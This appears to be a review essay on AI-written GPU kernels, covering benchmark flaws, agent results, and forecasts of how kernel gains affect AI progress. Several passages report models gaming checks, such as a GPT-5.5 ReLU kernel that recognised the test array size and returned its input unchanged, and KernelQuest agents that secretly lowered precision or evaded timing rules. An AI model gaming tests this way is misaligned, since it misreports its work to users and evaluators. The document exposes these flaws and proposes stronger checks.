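Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes the correctness check on 4 of the first 60 tasks in level 1. The check allows the output to differ from the reference output by a fixed amount, 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. One of the four tasks is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. The results in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, which is well within 0.01 of zero.

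Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' tests benefited from this. One applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each row contains 384 such pieces, and each piece added up to 1, so the rows added up to 384 instead of 1. The kernel still passed with a speedup of 1.74 times, and for two days they thought it was their best result. The other kernel recorded a speedup of 283 times but had written only 0.3% of its output. They noticed it because no kernel can be that much faster on a task where the time is spent moving data.

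KernelBench also checks for cheating by looking for calls to existing libraries, but neither kernel made any. Agarwal and colleagues suggest measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties such as the sum of a softmax row. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. The flaw is more serious if a company trains a model on KernelBench scores, because the training would reward such kernels.

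A narrow choice of inputs causes a similar problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it doesn't change these inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognised the size of the test array and returned the input unchanged, which was scored as a 374-fold speedup.

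Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every kernel on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, then the same numbers tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. They required each kernel to pass on all four versions but timed it only on the original. On single operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.37 to 1.17 times.

### What counts as PyTorch's speed

The choice of baseline distorted the scores even more. KernelBench's tasks use 32-bit numbers, which tensor cores can multiply only after shortening them to a format called TF32. A PyTorch user can turn on this conversion with one line of code, with little loss of accuracy for most neural networks. KernelBench had left it off, so an AI could beat PyTorch by calling Nvidia's own library with TF32 switched on.

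Zhang and colleagues gave PyTorch the same setting. This alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup on the level 2 tasks from 1.67 to 0.88 times. With both corrections, its average over all levels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models they tested averaged above 1. These comparisons are with plain PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues did not test against torch.compile, but they expect that the models would have done worse against it on the longer tasks, because it also fuses operations.

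The 0.88 figure understates the kernels' usefulness because it includes slow kernels that a user would discard, which METR's averages leave out. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, so using the faster version for each task would have given an overall speedup. The model also had only five tries per task and never saw the results. On level 2 tasks in a 16-bit format, where plain PyTorch already uses tensor cores, its kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. This result is more relevant to AI companies, which rarely train in 32 bits.

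The original benchmark's small arrays also hid differences between kernels. PyTorch's ReLU took 0.013 milliseconds, so fixed delays could easily affect the measured time more than the quality of the code did. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the arrays, and the same operation now takes 6.97 milliseconds.

Agarwal and colleagues used a stricter baseline, comparing each kernel with the fastest of plain PyTorch, torch.compile and an earlier recorded timing of compiled code. Of the 56 tasks left after they excluded the four faulty ones, GPT-5.6 solved 51 correctly and beat the baseline on 22, where its median speedup was 1.235 times. The best open model they tried, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 17 and beat the baseline on three. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 10.7% of tasks at the first attempt in Triton but none in CUDA, mostly because its CUDA code failed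 to compile.

### Engineers' kernels as the target

PyTorch is easier to beat on some operations than on others. Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses human-written solutions as the standard instead. Engineers at Turing, a company that sells AI training data, wrote a Triton solution for each of 100 tasks, and an agent passes a task only if it matches their speedup on the same L40S GPU within an hour. The median target is 1.78 times the speed of plain or compiled PyTorch, whichever is faster.

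| System | Runs that passed | Tasks passed at least twice in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.0% | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.0% | 22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.7% | 20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.3% | 14 |

Each model ran in a different agent program. Opus 5 used 50 minutes per task on average while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 15, so some of the gap may come from how long the agents ran.

In 170 of the 1,200 runs, an agent reached the target speed but broke a rule. Only 387 runs passed, so judging by speed alone would have added 44% to the number of successes. One task combined attention with three simpler operations on 32-bit numbers. Eleven of its twelve runs beat the target speedup of 1.63 times, but Turing accepted only the slowest of them, at 1.70 times. Eight of the others used numbers with fewer bits, either directly or to imitate 32-bit arithmetic. Another replaced attention with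 an approximate formula and ran 27.86 times as fast, but that result did not hold when the inputs changed.

Many users would be happy to have TF32, which KernelQuest forbids on these tasks and Zhang and colleagues treat as normal. Either rule is fair if it applies to both sides of the comparison. A kernel that lowers precision without permission is a problem because its speedup has little to do with better code. Precision also matters in reading the results of *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose agent, KernelPro, achieved average speedups of 2.42, 4.69 and 5.30 times on KernelBench's three levels. In one of the paper's examples, the recommendations that led to a 2.8-fold gain included a move to 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic.

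### How much of a model's time new kernels can reach

Calculating Amdahl's ratio also requires an operation's share of the running time, which kernel benchmarks do not measure. Agarwal and colleagues measured it by recording every kernel that ran in seven workloads on A100s. They counted FlashAttention and Nvidia's matrix multiplication and convolution kernels as already optimal. They counted most of the rest, such as softmax, normalisation, sums and table lookups, as addressable.

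| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected saving | Days of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type model, 70 billion parameters, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% | 5 |
| ResNet-50 (images), inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | – | – |
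| ResNet-50 (images), training | 29.0% | 55.3% | – | – |
| DLRM (recommendations), training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% | 15 |
| DLRM (recommendations), inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% | 20 |

Larger language models spend a greater share of their time on matrix multiplication, so they benefit least from new kernels for other operations. Infinitely fast kernels for every addressable operation in the 70-billion-parameter model would save 8.9% of its running time, equivalent to three weeks of compute growth. For DLRM inference, the same limit is equivalent to 6.5 months of compute growth.

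The projections are much lower than these limits because an AI does not beat the baseline every time. To estimate how often it does on recommendation models, Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks. GPT-5.6 won on five of them, or 41.7%, with a median speedup of 1.552 times. The saving for DLRM inference is then

$$0.582 \times 0.417 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.552}\right) = 0.0863$$

The 1.32% figure for the language model comes from the same calculation with 0.089 in place of 0.582, so it assumes that the AI does as well on a language model's operations as on a recommender's. The KernelBench results, a win rate of 37.0% and a median speedup of 1.235 times, give a saving of only 0.63%, or a day and a half of compute growth.

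The recommender's figure is uncertain for a different reason. A single kernel, which looks up and adds rows of a table, takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. If an AI sped up that kernel by the median factor, that alone would save 13%, which is most of the projected gain. An average win rate over 12 tasks cannot predict whether the AI would succeed on this particular kernel. The kernel's name also suggests that the profile shows plain PyTorch. Agarwal and colleagues found that torch.compile makes some table lookups four times as fast. If it did the same here, the kernel's share of inference time would fall to about 13% before an AI optimized it.

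KernelEvolve brought gains of over 25% and 60% to Meta's advertising models, which suggests that the projection is too low for a long search. KernelEvolve can take hundreds of search steps on one operation, while GPT-5.6 achieved its wins without such a search.

### Is matrix multiplication already optimal?

The low figure for language models depends on the assumption that nobody can improve the kernels in the "already optimal" group. Agarwal and colleagues' own results contradict this, because three of GPT-5.6's 22 verified speedups were convolutions, which belong to that group. Google's 1% saving on Gemini came entirely from one matrix multiplication kernel, and FlashAttention-4 ran up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's attention kernel. For training a mixture-of-experts model, Gai and colleagues' agent rewrote hand-tuned Triton kernels in lower-level code and made them 1.23 times as fast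 on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

No rewriting can make these kernels run faster than the chip's peak. A well-tuned matrix multiplication on an A100 reaches 80–90% of that peak. If the whole "already optimal" group runs at that level, perfect kernels would cut its running time by 10–20%, which is 9–17% of the total for the 70-billion-parameter model. So improving the group that Agarwal and colleagues set aside could save at least about as much time as improving the group they counted.

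A more modest gain of 5% on that group would save 4.1% of the running time, about three times the 1.3% projected for all the other operations. Together the two savings come to 5.4%, equal to about 13 days of compute growth. New kernels could therefore save language models more than 1.3% of their running time, though still not much on a mature chip.

The bound is also too strict for some optimisers. The optimiser step took 18.2% of the time in the Qwen training profile, and Agarwal and colleagues call it unbeatable because it only has to read each parameter and its gradient and write the parameter back. They calculate that moving this data takes 59 milliseconds, and they measured 56. Their claim holds for the simple optimiser they profiled, but Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, does several matrix multiplications per step, and a different algorithm can reduce that work.

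### Giving agents an expert's design

Muon is one of 26 tasks in *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which separates the ability to design a good kernel from the ability to implement it. The researchers took fast kernels that experts had written for programs such as vLLM and SGLang and described their designs in words. Each agent worked on every task twice, once with the description and once without, and never saw the experts' code.

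For Muon, the task is to update a batch of 4,096 by 11,008 matrices in five rounds. The direct method multiplies the full matrix twice per round, or ten times in all. The experts' design does most of its calculations on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, combines the effect of several rounds, and applies the result to the full matrix in one step. To keep rounding errors small, it does this once after two rounds and again at the end. This takes only four multiplications of the full matrix, but more of the smaller ones.

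The first level of the description is this change in the algorithm, the second covers which data to keep and where, and the third covers how to use the chip, for example by computing only half of each symmetric matrix. The agents still had to write the Triton code and choose the tile sizes.

The next table shows the speed of the agents' kernels on Nvidia's B200 as a percentage of the speed of the experts' kernels. Li and colleagues gave failed tasks a low fixed score, which affects only the results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

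| Model | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without any help, which none of the other four models did even with the design. The description still made its kernels 1.24 times as fast, and most of that gain came from the first level. Astra could already write and tune the code but had missed some of the better algorithms. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the advice about the chip than from the advice about data. With the design, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 25 of the 26 tasks, up from 21 and 22, but their speed scores rose by only 14% and 19%.

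The agents' win over the experts means somewhat less than it seems to, because the agents tuned their kernels for 85 known cases, while the experts' kernels come from general software that has to work for many models and array sizes. An engineer who tuned for the same cases might also have beaten the general software. But a company that serves one model knows its array sizes too, so the agents' advantage would be real there.

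A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference gave human direction a larger role. Contestants had to write kernels that ran faster on a B200 than those from FlashInfer, an open-source library for serving language models. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from the Chinese company Baidu and compares it with kernels from agents that worked alone. The speedups over FlashInfer are the paper's own measurements, not official contest scores.

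| Task | Agents alone | Agents with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to selected tokens | 14.54× | 29.68× |
| Selecting those tokens | 3.81× | 18.05× |
| Gated delta network (a layer with a running state), reading a prompt | 1.03× | 13.70× |
| Gated delta network, generating text | 0.83× | 1.12× |
| Mixture of experts in 8-bit numbers | 0.27× | 1.62× |

The kernels made with experts' help were faster on all five tasks, by a factor of four on average. Baidu's engineers collected good reference code, built the tests and profiling tools, and decided which versions to keep, but did not write the kernels themselves. When the agents stopped making progress, the engineers switched to another model or programming language.

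It is hard to say how much of the factor of four came from the engineers' judgement, because the agents working alone ran in a different program (LoongFlow) from the assisted ones (Codex and Claude Code). Baidu mainly used GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than all the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Li and colleagues' comparison. Given how well GPT-6 Astra did alone a few months later, the gap would probably be smaller now.

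### Where people are still needed

For a standard operation on one GPU, with a reliable test and known array sizes, the best agents can now write a fast kernel without an expert's help. METR's broader tests support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its optimisation tasks. Less than two years earlier, METR's agents could not adapt an existing attention kernel.

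People who work with the agents also get results sooner as the models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A person directed the work in both groups, so the pilot does not measure how much the person contributed.

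Agents are less reliable on larger software. In more than 60% of the failures on KernelQuest's whole-model tasks, the submitted file would not load, contained no working Triton kernel, or got around the timing rules. According to Turing, the strongest agent in Snowflake's FastKernels benchmark reached only 0.94 times the speed of the kernels already used in a serving program.

Someone also has to decide what a kernel is allowed to change. GPT-5.5 could pass a test by returning a ReLU's input unchanged because the test had no negative numbers. An engineer who knew the operation's purpose would have included some. Experts can also still suggest better algorithms, even to GPT-6 Astra. Most of these benchmarks run on a single GPU, so they provide little information about the exchange of data between chips.

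## Forecasts of what better tools can still add

The best AI agents can now write a fast kernel for a standard operation without an expert, so more kernels may soon run about as fast as their chips allow. How much that would add depends on how far today's software is from the limit. If a large training run uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic rate and could use at most 80%, perfect software would double its speed. Developers can make that gain only once, and it equals 5.2 months of growth in training compute at a fivefold yearly rate (six months at a fourfold rate).

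### A ceiling on utilisation

The room for improvement depends heavily on the starting point:

| Utilisation now | Largest possible speedup | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 10.3 |
| 30% | 2.7× | 7.3 |
| 40% | 2× | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.6× | 3.5 |
| 70% | 1.14× | 1.0 |

A ceiling of 80% is generous, because a large matrix multiplication reaches about that much by itself, without the memory-bound steps and communication of a whole run. Even single kernels rarely reach it. FlashAttention-4 reached 71% of the B200's peak, and Nvidia then had AI agents spend seven days searching for a better attention kernel. According to maderix's blog post *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* (2026), the kernel they found beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% and Nvidia's own library by 3.5%. Its top speed was 1,668 trillion operations a second, or 74% of the peak.

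Software improvements have made training on the same Nvidia chip 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast each year. At the slower rate, Google's 46% utilisation for PaLM in 2022 would have reached 80% by 2025 if chips and models had stopped changing. Instead, the utilisation of large training runs has shown no upward trend since 2022.

### Why the gap reopens

New chips are the most regular cause. For example, FlashAttention-2's utilisation fell from the A100 to the B200. New model designs also introduce operations that nobody has tuned, such as the unusual attention mechanism in DeepSeek's V4.

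Shorter number formats have the same effect, because they raise the peak. If a run at 40% of the 8-bit peak gained as much from 4-bit numbers as Llama 3.1 405B did, it would reach 28% of the new peak. The run would be faster, and the largest possible further speedup would grow from 2× to 2.8×.

Serving and reinforcement learning may have more room for improvement than pretraining, but better kernels cannot fix all of their low utilisation. When a model generates text for 32 users at once, it does roughly 32 operations for each byte of weights it reads. An H100 needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so multiplying by the weights can use at most about 11% of its peak, however good the kernel is. In that case, faster serving has to come from larger batches, lower-precision numbers or methods such as guessing several tokens at once.

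Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, has the same problem because the model must first generate the attempts. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected reinforcement learning to become the majority of training compute. If a run spends half its time generating text and half updating weights, doubling the speed of generation makes the whole run 1.33 times as fast, a gain equal to 2.1 months of compute growth.

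Engineers can keep finding large speedups for decades without exceeding the performance ceiling of any one chip. But past growth in training compute already includes the gains from closing the gap between each new chip's actual performance and its ceiling. Better tools add to that trend only if they close the gap sooner or more completely than engineers used to.

### A 2023 forecast of diminishing returns

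In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* (2023), Brian Chau predicted that further work on compilers and kernels would bring only small gains. He compared general-purpose compilation to powering a giant flashlight with a nuclear plant and pointing it at solar panels. Removing the flashlight saves a lot of energy, but this can be done only once. Chau thought hand-written CUDA kernels had already removed the equivalent waste from machine learning. In his view, a senior engineer might write a slightly faster kernel than a junior engineer, but both kernels would be much faster than automatically generated code.

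Chau therefore concluded that kernel optimisation "has exhausted its low-hanging fruit". He saw similar patterns across machine learning, expected hardware costs to become a tighter constraint, and inferred that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5%.

Two readers disagreed in the comments on Brian Chau's cross-post to the Effective Altruism Forum. One expected AI programming assistants to learn kernel optimisation, which would make experiments cheaper and let new algorithms compete with established ones. The other, who wrote in detail about hardware design, replied that the room for improvement depends on the workload, and recalled that early versions of cuDNN already exceeded 90% of peak speed on some image networks around 2015.

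That recollection partly supports Chau, since a library at 90% has little left to gain. But the transformer did not exist in 2015, and no attention kernel made good use of the chip until 2022.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The easy kernel gains are gone | Wrong for new chips and models; closer for mature ones, as the slowing gains on the H100 show |
| Generated code stays far behind engineers' code | Wrong. GPT-6 Astra's kernels beat those of experts on one benchmark |
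| New operations start out slow | Right, though templates and agents now shorten the wait |
| AI progress is slowing | Wrong |
| A commenter: AI assistants will learn to optimise kernels | Right |

The clearest evidence on overall progress comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that these horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

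Chau's inference from kernels to AI progress would have been weak even if he had been right about kernels, because most of the growth in training compute came from more and better chips, bigger budgets and longer runs.

### Where a faster kernel enters a forecast

Models of automated AI research usually divide progress into compute and software, but kernels are hard to place in either category. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, uses a similar definition that also includes data. A faster kernel runs the same operations in less time, so under Epoch's definition it counts as more compute, although an engineer would call it software.

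The simplest of these models has eight parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), algorithmic efficiency $S$ improves at the rate

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As $f$ rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. A larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The share $f$ itself grows with "effective compute", the product of $C$ and $S$.

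The model has no term for kernels, but one can treat better kernels as a rise in $C$. If they doubled $C$ permanently, algorithms would at first improve 1.6 times as fast. The boost would then fade, because researchers would reach the harder ideas sooner. Compared with its level without the faster kernels, $S$ would be 1.65 times as high after one year, 1.9 times after two years, and twice as high in the long run. These figures assume no extra automation and that $\zeta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.7, near the middle of METR's ranges.

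With the doubled compute included, effective compute would end up four times as high. METR assumes that at the start of 2026 $S$ grows fivefold a year and $C$ grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The kernels would therefore bring progress forward by about 6.5 months, or by 5.5 to 11 months across METR's range for $\beta$. This is more than the 3.2 months that doubling effective compute would give directly, because faster kernels also speed up the search for algorithms. But the lead does not keep growing, and the rate of progress returns to what it was.

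METR's median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 10% of a thousandfold rise and 4% of a ten-millionfold rise, so a cap on kernel gains would barely change the forecast.

The AI Futures Model, a 33-parameter model that METR simplified, divides automated research into coding and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Kernel writing would count as coding. The forecasters expect further coding gains to matter less and less once AI has automated coding, because a company runs short of compute for experiments. Their forecast for superhuman coding is about five years later than in their previous model, and including this limit accounts for about one of those years.

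The fastest scenarios in the AI Futures Model depend on improvements in research taste. In 38% of simulations, these improvements alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. An acceleration driven by taste needs no extra compute, so a limit on kernel gains would not rule it out, though faster experiments would still make it happen somewhat sooner.

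The AI Futures Project has since shortened its timelines for other reasons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later update moved the timelines slightly earlier again.

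Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole economy and includes research on both hardware and software, each of which makes computing more productive. Kernel improvements could count as either, and the choice matters mainly because a forecaster could count them twice. A trend in operations performed already includes past kernel gains, unlike a trend in the number of chips.

### Can faster kernels relax the compute limit?

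In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the main question is how fast AI could improve if AI researchers became abundant but chips did not. The analysis uses a formula that economists apply to labour and machines:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. If $\rho$ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With unlimited labour, the $L$ term disappears and the pace approaches $2^{-1/\rho} K$. The limit is proportional to compute, so kernels that doubled the speed of every experiment would double it:

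| $\rho$ | Maximum pace now | After a doubling from kernels |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 4× |
| −0.4 | 6× | 11× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 64× |
| −0.15 | 102× | 203× |

Epoch has used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing. Forethought considers −0.2 to 0 more likely for AI research, partly because abundant AI labour could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise "every part of the stack", which includes kernels and compilers.

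Forethought also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that their number can grow without new chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Faster kernels have a similar effect. Forethought argues that experiments need not be close in size to the largest training runs to be useful. Over the past ten years, the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms have kept improving.

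The sceptic's stronger argument is that the gains from optimisation eventually run out. Once every experiment uses its chips well, further progress needs more chips or better ideas, and ideas get harder to find. This is hard to dispute for kernels, because a kernel cannot exceed the chip's peak performance. Algorithmic efficiency, however, has no known ceiling close to its current level.

Every new idea arrives with slow kernels, so researchers would benefit each time if agents could write fast ones within an hour. This would still be a single step up in the pace of research, because agents cannot remove the same delay twice. For unusual designs, the step could be much larger than a doubling, since untuned code has sometimes been eight or ten times too slow.

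Faster kernels have one advantage over extra chips: they shorten each experiment, while extra chips mostly let a laboratory run more experiments at once. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page argued that limits on running experiments in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. If researchers often have to wait for one result before designing the next test, halving the wait may help more than doubling the number of tests.

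Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If better kernels doubled effective compute, algorithms would still have to raise it at least another 50,000-fold. A cap on kernel gains therefore doesn't determine whether such a rise is possible.

| Model | Does it count kernel gains? | Treatment of limited compute | If kernels can add only 2× |
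|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Only as extra compute | More compute always helps, with diminishing returns | Progress arrives 5.5–11 months earlier |
| AI Futures Model | No separate term | Experiments become the bottleneck after AI automates coding | Earlier milestones; fast scenarios still depend on taste |
| Forethought | As part of optimising the stack | A hard limit on pace if $\rho$ is negative | The limit doubles once |

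### Replacing the Triton compiler with a language model

The forecasts above assume that somebody will write the kernels. A related dispute is whether AI agents will write them with or without compilers. Triton's compiler normally turns a kernel into Nvidia's PTX instructions through several intermediate forms. In *AI as a Compiler* (September 2026), Costa, Castes and colleagues skipped those forms and had GPT-6 Astra write the PTX directly.

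Their system gives the model the Triton code, the array sizes, the number of threads and the target GPU. The model writes a first version, and a separate program assembles it, tests it on difficult random inputs, times it and profiles it. The model then diagnoses what is slowing the kernel, and several copies of the model try different fixes. Only versions that are correct and faster advance to the next round.

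Costa and colleagues took care with the baseline. They used Triton 3.6, searched for the best settings on each GPU and removed unnecessary boundary checks. They tested 12 common kernels on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and ten from recent research papers on the B200. The system produced working code for all 22, at these speeds relative to Triton:

| Kernel | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|
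| ReLU and three other simple functions | within about 1% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 0.83× on the H100, about 1× on the L40S and B200 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 1.61× on the H100, 1.15× on the L40S, about 1× on the B200 |
| Softmax | 1.08–1.29× |
| Convolution | 1.17–2.23× |
| FlashAttention, B200 | 1.37× |
| Two Mamba-2 kernels, B200 | 1.07× and 1.10× |
| Two BitDelta kernels, B200 | 2.51× and 3.34× |

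The biggest gains came from optimizations that Triton's compiler does not make. For BitDelta, which stores a fine-tuned model's weight changes as single bits, the AI wrote code that unpacks those bits directly into the tensor cores' inputs. For attention, the AI gave each thread a whole row of scores, so threads did not have to exchange partial results for the softmax.

The FlashAttention result is less impressive when compared with expert code. If this Triton baseline was as fast as the one Zadouri and colleagues compared with FlashAttention-4, the AI's version would run at 51–65% of FlashAttention-4's speed.

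Results also varied between attempts. Five FlashAttention runs gave speedups from 1.08 to 1.37, with a mean of 1.24. Models have only recently become able to compete with Triton at all. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97 times, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna never produced an acceptable kernel.

Costa and colleagues tested whether Astra was just recalling familiar kernels by giving it random programs of about 150 lines that computed nothing recognisable. Astra compiled every one correctly. It also followed the code when a function named ReLU had comments specifying a different function.

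Compiling this way costs far more than using Triton, which compiles a kernel in milliseconds. Simple kernels mostly cost under $1.50 in model fees, and convolutions and matrix multiplications cost about $5–12. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $15 search that makes an attention kernel 1.37 times as fast pays for itself once the new kernel has done work that would have taken the old one 28 GPU-hours. A company serving a model on 1,000 GPUs would recover the $15 within minutes. A researcher who changes a layer twenty times a day would probably prefer the ordinary compiler.

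### What a compiler still offers

Random tests can miss errors, so Costa and colleagues also tried requiring a proof. They used Volta, a program that traces a kernel's calculations symbolically and checks that they match the original. Volta did not support many of the newer chips' instructions, and the AI had to avoid them:

| Kernel on the B200, 16-bit | Tests only | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
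| ReLU | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 0.24× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |

Costa and colleagues then added the missing instructions to Volta. The extended version could verify the AI's unrestricted code for ten of the 12 common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. It could not verify either BitDelta kernel, and those two had the largest speedups. The extension increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in any of the new rules could let a wrong kernel pass. Volta treats numbers as exact, so it does not check rounding errors.

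The best argument for compilers is that engineers can check a transformation once and reuse it on thousands of programs. To illustrate the alternative, maderix gives the example of a company that runs five model designs on four kinds of chip, in three number formats and four ranges of batch size. Each of the 240 combinations might need its own kernel, tests and repairs after a driver update. A compiler can also fuse operations across a whole model, while an agent working on one kernel does not see the kernels around it.

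maderix's main example is llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its developers had written separate kernels by hand for every kind of processor. In April 2026 they replaced them with templates that generate the code, which removed about 11,000 lines and made some large models 2.1 times as fast.

The argument from correctness is weaker than it sounds because compilers have bugs too, as Anthropic discovered with XLA. An agent can also examine a whole model if an engineer provides it, as in some newer systems.

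Agents may do worse on chips with little public documentation, where a cheap substitute for a compiler would be most useful. maderix cites a test on unfamiliar instruction sets in which GPT-5.2 solved 56% of basic operations and almost no complete blocks of a model. The much newer GPT-6 Astra may do better, but Costa and colleagues tested it only on Nvidia's well-documented GPUs. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports a more optimistic claim from Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, who said his team had used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours.

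Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes compilers, called such hopes "very overblown" in the same article, because writing code is only a small part of producing software that runs well in commercial use. Both men have products to sell. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, called verification the biggest bottleneck, which fits the Volta results. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* also found that AI-written kernels were promising but that results varied across vendors' chips.

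The most likely outcome is a division of labour in which compilers produce adequate code for everything in moments, and agents spend money on the few kernels that take up most of the running time. Agents already share the work with a compiler when they write Triton, as Meta's KernelEvolve mostly does. Which tool writes the final instructions matters little for the pace of AI progress, because both face the same performance ceiling. They differ in how soon they bring a new chip or an unusual model close to it.

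### Measurements that would separate the forecasts

Most published utilisation figures describe pretraining. A laboratory could settle much of the argument about remaining gains by measuring all its chips for a month and recording how much time went to pretraining, reinforcement learning, serving and small experiments. It would also need to report how close each kind of work came to its hardware limit, which is memory speed for memory-bound work. If small experiments ran at a tenth of the speed their chips allow, better tools could make research far more than twice as fast.

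Repeated tests on the same chip would show whether agents increase the maximum gain or only achieve the same gains sooner. If they only achieve them sooner, a new chip's software should improve faster in its first months than the A100's did, then level off earlier at about the same utilisation. A simple measure of this speed would be the time from a chip's first shipment to a kernel whose performance is within 10% of the eventual best. For attention on the H100, that time was at most 21 months.

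The value of extra compute for research is harder to measure. In a November 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate about a software intelligence explosion rests on shaky data and needs experiments. A kernel upgrade that gives some teams twice as much useful compute overnight would make a poor experiment, because no laboratory measures research output precisely enough to tell the predicted effects apart. Under Forethought's formula, doubling compute today would raise the pace of research by a factor of 1.41 if $\rho$ is 0, 1.38 if it is −0.4 and 1.33 if it is −1.

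A larger change would be more informative. The formula predicts that if a laboratory cut some teams to a tenth of their usual compute, their output would fall to 32%, 24% or 18% of its former level for the same three values. The teams would need comparable projects and several months, and the laboratory would have to accept slower work from the teams with less compute.
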